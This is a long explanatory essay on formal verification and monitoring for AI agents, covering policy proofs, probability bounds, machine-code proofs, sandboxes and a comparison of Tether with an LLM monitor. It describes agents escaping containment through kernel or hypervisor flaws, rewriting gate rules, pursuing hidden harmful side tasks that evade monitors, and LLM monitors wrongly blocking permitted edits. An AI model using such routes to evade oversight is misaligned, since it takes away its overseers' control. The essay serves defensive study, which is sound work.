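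Suppose the requirement is that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. Candidate formulas might demand a certificate and a signed token, only a certificate, or any valid credential. A solver orders them from strictest to loosest. The search starts from a strict formula that a language model has accepted and moves to a looser one only if the model judges that the extra cases still meet the requirement. Wrongly rejecting a step leaves the formula too strict but still safe, so only a wrongly accepted step can let a violation through. The method gave safe results in all 20 cases, although checks on a further 152 requirements found at least three unsafe results. In a refund chatbot, an overly strict formula would send more correct answers to staff.

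### Contracts for generated policy code

Code is an easier output to verify than prose because it has an exact meaning. A filter can't recognise every safe program, but it can demand a proof and reject any program that lacks one. *VeriGuard*, which Google researchers published in October 2025, does this for code that a language model writes to police an agent. The model turns a security request in plain language into a Python function and a contract for it. For the shop's refund rule, the contract could be:

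```
{ amount and price are whole numbers of cents }
    decision = policy(amount, price, refunded)
{ decision = allow  ⇒  0 < amount ≤ price ∧ ¬refunded }
```

The first line is the precondition and the last is the postcondition. A verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the code meets the contract for all inputs. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model, which revises the code or the contract. A model also writes the contract, so a user has to confirm that it matches the original request.

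While the agent runs, another model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments, and no proof covers this step. If that model took the price from a customer's message instead of the order record, the verified function would approve a $600 refund on a $60 jug. One of the system's own prompts contains an example of this problem, in which a user asks for an email to alex@example.com and to someone named Dona, whose address the text does not give. The sample output lists dona@example.com as a recipient, so a policy that allowed only example.com addresses would accept an address that the model had guessed.

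On a benchmark of attacks against agents, *VeriGuard* and a simpler guardrail that asked a language model whether each action broke the policy both reduced the attack success rate to zero for all four models tested. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, agents completed 63.3% of their legitimate tasks under *VeriGuard* and 40.2% under the simpler guardrail. Generating the code, clarifying the request and running tests had already reduced successful attacks to zero before the proof step, so the benchmark can't show how much security the proof added. On a second benchmark, which covers what different users are allowed to do on the web, *VeriGuard* made the right decision in 95 to 97% of cases. Its remaining mistakes must come from the contract or the arguments, since the code had passed its proof.

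### Bounding how often a model breaks a rule

A filter or gate gives no protection once it is removed, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can run it without either. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses the model itself. For a given prompt, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response breaks a rule.

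A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER stores the beginnings of responses in a tree and repeatedly picks the most probable entry that it has not resolved. If the entry is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all the next tokens. If the entry is a complete response, a program checks whether it breaks the rule.

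Suppose the complete responses that pass the check have a total probability of 90%, those that fail have 2%, and the remaining 8% is unresolved. The violation rate is then between 2%, if everything unresolved would pass, and 10%, if it would all fail. If a thousand customers sent this exact message, the shop should expect between 20 and 100 bad replies. More checking can only narrow the interval, so the user can stop at any point and still have correct bounds.

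Wadhwa and colleagues show the steps on a toy model that is asked to list files and answers with a shell command. The rule forbids commands containing `rm`, `chmod` or the name of the password file. After eight runs of the model, the lower and upper bounds on the violation rate are 9% and 42%. If the checker rejects a command as soon as a forbidden word appears, the lower bound rises to 17%.

Tests of BEAVER also covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% probability of producing a violation. For toxic language from Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved 279 of 300 prompts risky. A method that sampled responses and added up their probabilities proved 34 with the same limit on model runs, partly because a repeated sample provides no new information.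 BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

The method can also test whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues took cases in which a reasoning model had drafted code that passed a security check, then bounded the probability that its final answer would fail the same check. The final answer was risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these risky answers.

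These bounds are narrower than a safety guarantee for an agent. Responses in the experiments were at most 32 tokens long, shorter than most emails, and the work grows quickly with length. Each bound holds for only one prompt and one way of sampling from the model. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the results by drawing prompts at random from a large set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy test were risky for every model. But that figure is an average over the set, and an attacker picks the worst prompt. The definition of "safe" in these tests also allows a violation in up to one response in ten, a rate that a shop could accept for clumsy wording but not for payments.

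### Proofs about every input to a network

Neural network verification covers many inputs at once. Suppose the shop asks for a photo of the damage, and a small network labels it "broken" or "intact". The property that researchers study most is local robustness. If the network gives photo x₀ the label c, then

```
for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,  label(x) = c
```

If a classifier labels a photo of a jug as broken, a proof can show that no change of at most ε to the pixels will change the label. The proof covers only images within ε of that photo, and it doesn't show that the jug is broken.

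To prove such a property, a verifier calculates the range of values each layer can produce and passes that range to the next layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) compares the main methods. A small network extending one of the paper's examples shows how they differ. ReLU, a common operation, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

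```
x₁, x₂ ∈ [−1, 1]
y₁ = x₁ + x₂        y₂ = x₁ − x₂
out = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂)
```

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. Interval propagation records only the range of each value. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and the output is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 2.5 limit, because the method ignores that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs and can't both be 2.

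The CROWN method keeps that connection by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. For y between −2 and 2, ReLU(y) is at most y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2, which equals x₁ + 2, so the output is at most 3. This bound is tighter, but still not tight enough to settle the question.

The verifier can then split the problem by whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. If both inputs are positive, the output is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the output equals that input, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, the output is 0. So the output never exceeds 2, which proves the property. Two ReLUs give four cases, but n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ. Verifying even robustness alone is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

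*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly competition in which the field compares its tools. A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. The 2026 benchmarks included ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, as well as a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The properties to be verified include robustness and other limits on outputs for a defined region of inputs.

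Vorobyov and Ilyushin handled larger networks by dividing the parameters between two processors. They obtained a complete proof for a large image classifier with 100 categories. They also calculated bounds for an artificial network with over a billion parameters, but only to test memory use, and that network had just one hidden layer. Depth is a bigger problem than width. When they used plain intervals for some intermediate steps, the final bounds loosened by up to 6 in one network and by more than 700 in a deeper one, and bounds that loose rarely prove anything.

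A proof may not match the running network exactly, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules to deal with counterexamples so close to the limit that whether they count depends on rounding.

Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that existing network verifiers require one fixed output for each input, whereas a language model picks tokens at random and feeds each one back in. The property is also hard to apply to text, because a small change can reverse the meaning of a customer's message, as adding "not" does, while a slightly brighter photo still shows the same jug. These proofs are therefore most useful for small networks with measurable inputs, such as a damage classifier or a controller. For now, they can't establish how a language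 model will treat every customer.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to verify the consequences of a system's outputs. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world outside it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability. In a simple version, W is a set of possible worlds and δ is the highest risk that people will accept:

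```
for every w in W:   P(harm | the system's actions, w) ≤ δ
```

Using a set of worlds allows for uncertainty about which description is right.

Verifying outputs against a model of the world could cover harm that a rule about tool calls can't express. For example, when an AI system schedules power plants, a gate can check that each instruction has the right form and stays within a fixed limit, but a series of permitted instructions might still overload a line. With a model of the network's physics, a verifier could check the planned schedule before any plant receives it. If no proof arrived in time, the operator would use the ordinary control system. This could work even if the AI were untrusted and far more capable than its overseers, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People would have to examine the world model and the specification, but they wouldn't have to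 understand the AI.

Its supporters can also reply that everyone else relies on a world model. The refund proof assumes that the recorded price is right and that one call to the payment service causes one payment. A test assumes that future customers will resemble the test cases. Writing such assumptions down lets other people find the false ones.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, around this idea in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The original plan was to develop mathematical tools for world models and proofs, train AI systems to use them, and try the results in areas such as energy. By late 2025 ARIA had shifted the emphasis from training specialised AI systems to developing the tools. Dalrymple and colleagues had identified the labour of writing specifications and proofs by hand as one obstacle. Moon and Varshney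 name it too, and their pipeline suggests that language models can do much of this work.

The main objection is that no adequate world model exists for most of what a general agent does, and better proof tools don't solve this. To prove that an email will not mislead a customer, the verifier would need a model of how people read, what this customer already believes and what they will do next. Nobody can write one that is accurate enough. If the model omits how a harm comes about, a valid proof will not prevent that harm.

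A world model can leave out detail as long as the possibilities it allows include what really happens. For refunds, it could be enough to assume that the payment service may accept a request, reject it, or delay it for any length of time. But a model that allowed every possible human reaction to an email would include a harmful outcome for almost any email, so the verifier would block nearly all of them. Operators could also compare the model's predictions with events and shut the system down when they diverge. That helps with a power network, where an unexpected reading may come before any damage, but it helps little if the harm is the first sign of trouble.

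The approach therefore looks strongest where engineers already have reliable models, as they do for power networks and many machines, and weakest for open conversation. Statements about facts that a company records fall between the two. The shop could prevent the false promise of a refund without a model of its customers. Ordinary software could insert the sentence about the refund, taking the decision and the amount from the database, while the agent writes the rest of the email. An engineer could prove that this sentence always matches the record, although a filter would still have to catch a contradictory promise elsewhere in the email.

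## The case for verifying whole programs now that proofs are cheaper

The approaches described so far each cover one part of the system, mainly because proofs have taken a lot of work to write. If language models can write them, a team might be able to verify the parser, the loop, the refund tool and the sandbox as well as the gate. The trusted base would then shrink towards the specifications, the proof checker and the hardware.

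In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change the economics of verification in this way. Writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects invented steps and the model can try again. Checkers can have bugs, though. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean that let a bogus proof pass. Kleppmann also expected more demand for proofs, because people would otherwise have to review all the code that AI writes.

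### What proofs used to cost

The usual example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers verified in 2009. A kernel is the core of the system and controls memory, processes and devices. The proof showed that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day for each line of C. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. That effort alone was enough reason to follow Anderson's advice to keep the reference monitor small.

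Recent projects report large but widely varying time savings from using AI. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move, the component that stops a program from using the same data in conflicting ways. The proof took 27 working days, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. *lf-lean*, from the verification company Theorem, describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on it, roughly 1/350 of the 2.75 person-years that Theorem estimates the work would have taken by hand.

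Nobody did either job by hand for comparison, so both ratios depend on a guess. The translation was also unusually easy to specify, because a translated statement is correct if it means the same as the original. Theorem could therefore define correctness once for a whole class of statements, whereas the refund tool has no ready-made definition of correctness.

Proofs also need upkeep, since a change to the code can invalidate them. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust, and its engineers keep adding optimizations for particular processors. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and the proofs adapt to the rewrites. The slides quote Son Ho of Microsoft: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

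### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Easier proofs help a team only if it has specifications. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem showed how to get specifications from tests that developers have already written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, each a fuzz test from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source projects.

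A fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. A second program, the fuzzer, runs the test again and again with random or slightly altered bytes and records any input that makes it fail. A fuzz test for the refund agent's output parser could look like this:

```
def test(data):
    call = parse(data)
    if call is not None:
        assert parse(write(call)) == call
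```

The test parses the bytes. If they contain a tool call, it writes the call out as text, parses that text and checks that the result is the same call. A fuzzer might run this test a billion times without hitting the one input that breaks it. The theorem keeps the test and replaces the random bytes with a variable:

```
for every byte string d shorter than 64 MB,
running the compiled test on d ends in a normal exit
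```

The number of such strings has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors (such as writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data) and failed assertions. A proof for the parser would therefore also show that the assertion holds for every input below the limit.

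Software converts the fuzz tests into specifications, so nobody has to write all 239 by hand. The tests also reflect the library developers' useful choices about which functions to expose to hostile data.

The proofs are about machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. Because they cover the compiler's output, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. Working at this level also makes the proofs very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Proofs of that length are too long for a person to read, but the proof checker verifies them automatically.

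A false theorem has no proof, so any crash that the test can trigger must be found before the proof can succeed. While building the proofs, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These libraries had already been through OSS-Fuzz, so the bugs are good evidence that proofs can find errors that testing misses.

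The guarantee is still narrow. It covers only the code that a test reaches, for inputs under the size limit, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors, with a different version of the standard C library. A program that never crashes can also produce wrong results. If the output parser turned $60 into 60,000 cents every time, the test above would pass and the proof would still succeed.

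Proving stronger theorems about a program requires a fuller description of what the program should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. That standard described the correct output independently of the code, but someone would have to write such a description for most of the shop's software.

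### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind attempted a more demanding specification in November 2026. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of libsignal, the library that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. One is the handshake, in which two devices agree on their first secret key. The other is the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. The proofs establish four properties:

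- *Handshake secrecy:* an eavesdropper doesn't learn the first key.
- *Authentication:* nobody can pose as one of the two parties.
- *Forward secrecy:* someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security:* after such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the devices have exchanged fresh keys.

Cryptographers have long proved such properties of protocols on paper. But a sound protocol can have a faulty implementation, for instance one that reuses a key it should have deleted. Chaudhuri and colleagues connect the protocol's guarantees to the library's unmodified code, and describe their proofs as the first to do so for a widely used cryptographic protocol.

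People guide an AI agent as it drafts the specification in Lean, and they approve the result. A separate set of definitions describes what each instruction of a 64-bit ARM processor does to memory and registers. A team of AI agents then searches for proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so an agent can't substitute an easier theorem for one it fails to prove.

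The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, which leaves people with much less to check. But the trusted text is still three times as long as all of seL4's C code, and a mistake in it could make the theorem weaker than it looks. If the definition of one instruction is wrong, for example, the theorem is about a processor that behaves differently from the real one.

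There is some evidence that the specification rules out at least some insecure code. Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), a German news article, reports that the researchers put two old, already fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure, which would not have been possible with a vacuous specification. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and both were already known. Schock also reports that the whole process took four weeks, while this kind of task used to take expert teams years.

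The scope is smaller than "Signal" suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a test program built around the library, which handles one-to-one sessions and messages. The proofs do not cover other parts of libsignal or the app that displays the decrypted message.

### Programs on ordinary servers

Most servers use x86 processors, which have a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V or ARM ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what is, to Leip's knowledge, the first published proof that covers a complete run of an x86 Linux program built with glibc, the usual C library. Zellic, a security company, began the project with V12 only six weeks before the announcement.

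The function `strcmp`, which checks whether two pieces of text are the same, shows why x86 is harder. In the simple C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, it has 14 instructions on RISC-V, with 4 jumps. The glibc version for the processor in Zellic's test has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is hand-optimized for speed. A program that uses glibc can't avoid this code, since glibc calls `strcmp` during startup. A simple C program with glibc on x86 goes through about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code begins.

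Zellic's theorem covers every run of its example program, from the moment Linux loads it to the moment it exits. If the program's own code begins, the run ends in the specified way. The program may crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before then, including what it can print. The theorem assumes a particular processor model, that the kernel grants every memory request, and that nothing outside the process interferes. The framework handles only single-threaded, statically linked programs.

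An agent framework breaks several of these conditions. It runs many tasks at once, loads libraries while running, and is often written in a language such as TypeScript or Python, which needs a large runtime. A machine-code proof would have to cover that runtime too. For now, whole-program proofs are better suited to compiled components around the agent, such as file parsers, cryptographic libraries and perhaps a small gate.

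A smaller language could narrow the gap. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, and that the project used Verus, a Rust verification tool, on it. If an agent acts by writing short Python programs that call typed tools from a catalogue, the interpreter that runs those programs is part of the trusted base, and verifying it would remove a large item from that base.

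### Sixteen fixes to an agent framework

Tolmach and Klaus describe a quicker approach by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of events.

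Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification. They accept that the bugs were real, and they recommend the method for finding bugs because formalizing code makes hidden assumptions explicit, whether a person or a model does it. But they argue that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, for two reasons.

First, the proofs are about Claude's description of the code. Suppose the shop's real program resends a payment request if the first one times out, but Claude's description omits the timeout. Lean could then confirm that no order is ever refunded twice, even though the running program refunds the order twice whenever the payment service is slow to answer.

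Benchmark results suggest that such omissions are common. In one test that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd gets its servers to agree. Claude returned essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but resembled Etcd's code very little. Another description, of the coordination service ZooKeeper, kept old votes in the record that the real program overwrites. Descriptions by leading models scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

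Second, the theorem may not express the intended claim. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim becomes provable. In a separate study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having another language model review the statements helps only partly, since such reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in a further study.

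The first problem, a mismatch between the description and the real program, has known solutions. A translator with fixed rules, such as Aeneas, translates a given construct the same way every time, so correcting a rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it. Engineers can also compare the description with the real program by differential testing, as Cedar's developers do. Proofs about machine code avoid the translation, but they need an accurate model of the processor.

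The second problem is harder for an agent framework than for Signal. Cryptographers had already worked out what a secure messenger should guarantee. For a framework, a team might begin with statements like these, for every possible output of the model:

- A tool runs only after the gate has allowed that exact call.
- Each result goes back to the conversation that requested it.
- A call that the user has cancelled never runs later.
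- Every call eventually produces a result or an error.

The last statement is a liveness property, so a gate can't enforce it, but a proof about the whole loop could establish it, assuming that every tool either returns or times out. This is an advantage of verifying the program instead of monitoring it as it runs. But four statements aren't a specification of the framework, and some of Cherny's 16 fixes may well address errors that none of the four would rule out.

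### The layers under the gate

The machine-code proofs do not cover the operating system. Anthropic's proofs use a simplified Linux, and Zellic's assumes that the kernel works correctly. A verified gate relies on the same assumption.

If the gate and the agent's shell run as two processes on one Linux computer, only the kernel stops the agent from changing the gate's memory. An agent that exploited a flaw like Copy Fail, the Linux bug that Moon and Varshney cite, could give itself full privileges, then rewrite the gate's rules in memory or break effect exclusivity by taking the payment password. The kernel and the sandbox are therefore good targets for new proof capacity, especially if the agent has a shell and can run any attack code it writes.

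Where the gate runs also matters. Brooker's cloud design puts it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox is a virtual machine with its own kernel, an agent that takes over that kernel controls only the sandbox, and its network traffic must still pass through the gate. Containment then depends on the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into virtual machines, because the agent would need a second flaw there to escape. A hypervisor can be far smaller than Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, so it is a more realistic target for a proof.

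Some of these layers have proofs today, but the coverage is patchy. seL4 has the most complete proof, although the original version assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. seL4 can run Linux inside a virtual machine, but common agent platforms are built directly on Linux. AWS's partly verified Firecracker is closer to current practice, but it depends on the virtualization code in the host's Linux kernel, which those proofs don't cover. In December 2025 AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that keeps virtual machines apart on servers with its Graviton5 processors, and said it had formally verified that isolation.

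Containers, a lighter kind of sandbox, share the host's kernel, and nobody has verified the whole Linux kernel. The zlib proof covers one routine in it. The proofs for OpenShell and Tether cover policies, and both systems rely on the kernel to enforce the policy decisions.

Verification is also spreading to parts of AI infrastructure unrelated to isolation. Slides by de Moura describe a compiler for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, with about 200,000 lines of Lean. The chip's instruction set changes several times a week, and the developers use Lean and AI to keep the definitions up to date. The long-term goal is to prove that compiling a program never changes its meaning, which would protect the model's calculations from compiler errors.

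### Do cheap proofs end the need to choose?

For some properties, teams may rarely need to choose which components to verify. Absence of crashes means the same thing for every program, and existing tests supply the program-specific details. If a team can get such a proof for each of its parsers with little human work, it has no reason to prioritize some over others.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, however, expects obstacles to remain for large projects even as AI lowers the cost of specifications and proofs. It says funders could make a risky investment in AI that can verify projects of more than a million lines, or they could verify small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines with tools that exist or soon will. It also warns that people may not adopt verified code, a problem that cheaper proofs would not solve.

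Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move to the specification, and companies that have tried the new methods report the same. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a cryptography project in which Claude produced the proofs with little help, because the proof checker rejected wrong proofs. Writing the definitions and theorems that people had to trust was harder. The team set each Lean theorem next to the English version from its paper to make review easier. The work exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics: one protocol hid its secrets slightly less perfectly than the paper claimed.

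Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification and agrees that AI has brought it into the mainstream. But the label "formally verified" gives Keles little confidence in a system, because people use it for many different things and verified systems can still have bugs. A buyer would have to ask which property the developers proved, about which version of the code, and under which assumptions.

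The evidence favours the view that developers will have to choose which parts of a program to specify, instead of which parts to prove. The largest proof efforts relied either on a property that fits any program or on one that experts had spent years defining. A shop that wants to prove anything else has to decide what its software should do, and someone has to check the specification. The refund rule has three conditions, which a manager can check in a few minutes. A specification as long as Signal's would take weeks to review, so the shop would still have to decide which parts of its agent are worth that effort.

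## How much harm a formal rule can catch

A long specification is worth writing only if it covers harm that matters. The refund rule prevents a loss of only a few hundred dollars on a jug. Sceptics argue that the worst harms an AI system could cause involve living bodies, human minds or physical machinery, and that nobody can describe these precisely enough to prove anything about them.

### Proofs about programs and harms in the world

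Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes this case against an ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). That paper describes how proofs could stop a terrorist group that uses AI to create and spread a virus. The AI would not produce a design without a proof that the design was safe for people, and neither DNA synthesis machines nor the group's drones would operate without a proof of safety. Dickson raises the same objections to the Guaranteed Safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues.

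Dickson first describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory successfully used a verification tool on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool ruled out failures caused by bugs in the program, but it did not prove that the descent would succeed or that the computer's transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

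Proving that a DNA sequence is safe would require a model of the human body that does not yet exist. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier would have to predict its effects on a person over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

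Misinformation has no formal definition. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context. To check a chatbot's answer for misinformation, a verifier would likewise have to know where the answer will appear and who will read it. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical.

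Dickson also doubts that people could use such a proof if they had one. The buyer of a synthesis machine would still have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with the models they depend on. The large proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 are about software, so they don't answer this objection.

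In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's specific points but argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones whose safety is provable. Another commenter objects that Dickson exaggerates the proposal, which included synthesis machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known sequences doesn't require simulating a body. But the list would not contain a virus that an AI had just designed, which was the threat in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario.

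According to a third commenter, a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors against each other, or that no attack makes it depart from its specified behaviour. Proving that the program never harms anything else is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every system the program could reach. For example, the program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Likewise, a proof about the shop's gate can show that there are limits on what the agent does to the shop's own records, but it can't show that the permitted emails will never hurt anyone.

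Both sides see value in verifying some systems. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with easier targets, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile for AI systems that run power plants and water treatment. The two sides disagree about how much of the serious harm has to pass through an interface that engineers can specify. Tests on agents can measure that share only for the harms that agents cause today.

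### What Tether blocked

Sistla and colleagues, who built Tether, the monitor that tracks labels on files, ran one such test. They took recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, one for system administration and one for software engineering, and replayed the commands step by step in copies of the original environments. In the benign runs, the agent did only its main task, while in the adversarial runs it also pursued a harmful side task. The same rules applied to every run. The file labels and permitted hosts came only from the description of the main task.

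For comparison, the researchers gave the same runs to an LLM monitor, a second language model that judges whether a proposed action is acceptable. As the monitor, they used Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy as text.

| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
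| LLM monitor, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| LLM monitor with the written policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

By default, the LLM monitor often blocked file edits that the task explicitly allowed. The written policy corrected much of this, but the monitor then let through some requests to hosts the policy did not permit. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either setup, because the command line doesn't show what a script will do. Tether can block these attacks because it observes what the script does.

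Tether's lead came mostly from the system-administration benchmark. On the software-engineering benchmark, Tether blocked all 145 attacks and 5.0% of benign runs, while the LLM monitor with the written policy blocked 143 attacks and 1.7% of benign runs.

Two choices in the evaluation favour Tether. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks until it no longer blocked too many benign runs, so the policy would probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. They also scored only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The perfect score therefore shows that the rules fit the attacks Tether can trace, but not that Tether can trace every attack. Their separate adversarial testing had the same restriction.

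The researchers also examined runs that were left out of the main test but could still be replayed. In 28.2% of these runs on the system-administration benchmark and 22.1% on the software-engineering benchmark, judging the run depended on what some content meant, so no formal monitor could have handled it. For example, an agent might make a malicious change to a file it was allowed to edit. The percentages appear to be shares of the runs left out of the main test, not of all runs or all attacks. The paper gives no counts, so they can't be converted into the share of attacks that formal rules would miss.

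A stricter policy could intercept another 36.3% of the runs by forbidding background processes, or another 71.5% by forbidding database access. Many honest agents also need a database, so forbidding access would make Tether much less useful.

### Why most blocks would be false alarms

The benchmarks contain about one attack for every five benign runs, but real attacks are probably much rarer. At the earlier example's rate of one attack in 1,000 runs, 100,000 runs include 100 attacks and 99,900 benign runs. At the rates measured on the benchmarks, the monitors would perform as follows:

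| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100 | 0 | about 4,700 |
| LLM monitor, default rules | 92 | 8 | about 9,700 |
| LLM monitor with the written policy | 89 | 11 | about 3,500 |

Even with a monitor that misses nothing, very few blocks would be real attacks:

```
100 / (100 + 4,700) ≈ 2.1%
```

Tether's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly one forty-seventh of the measured rate, for half of the runs it blocks to be real attacks. The calculation also assumes that Tether can trace every attack. If a quarter of the attacks depended on meaning, which Tether can't trace, it would block 75 of the 100 attacks and still stop about 4,700 benign runs.

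In 50 of the 74 benign runs that Tether blocked, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, for instance while installing a package. In 7 others, it had contacted a host that the task did not list. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these actions, and many users would agree. The remaining 17 runs involved commands such as a text search over the whole disk, which Tether counts as reading secret files. If only those 17 count as false positives, the rate is about 1.1%, which would still mean more than ten false alarms for every attack.

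The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a block. If a person must approve each blocked action, reviewers will find that about 47 of every 48 are harmless and may stop reading them carefully. AWS gave this approval fatigue as a reason not to rely on human approval. If the agent instead receives an error message and finds another way to do the task, a false alarm does much less harm.

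The problem is also limited to monitors that treat an action as a sign of an attack, which the refund gate doesn't do. A $600 refund on a $60 jug is wrong whether the request comes from a thief, a confused model or a careless employee. If the rule and the order record are correct, every denial is justified, however rare attacks are.

### How many written rules a program can enforce

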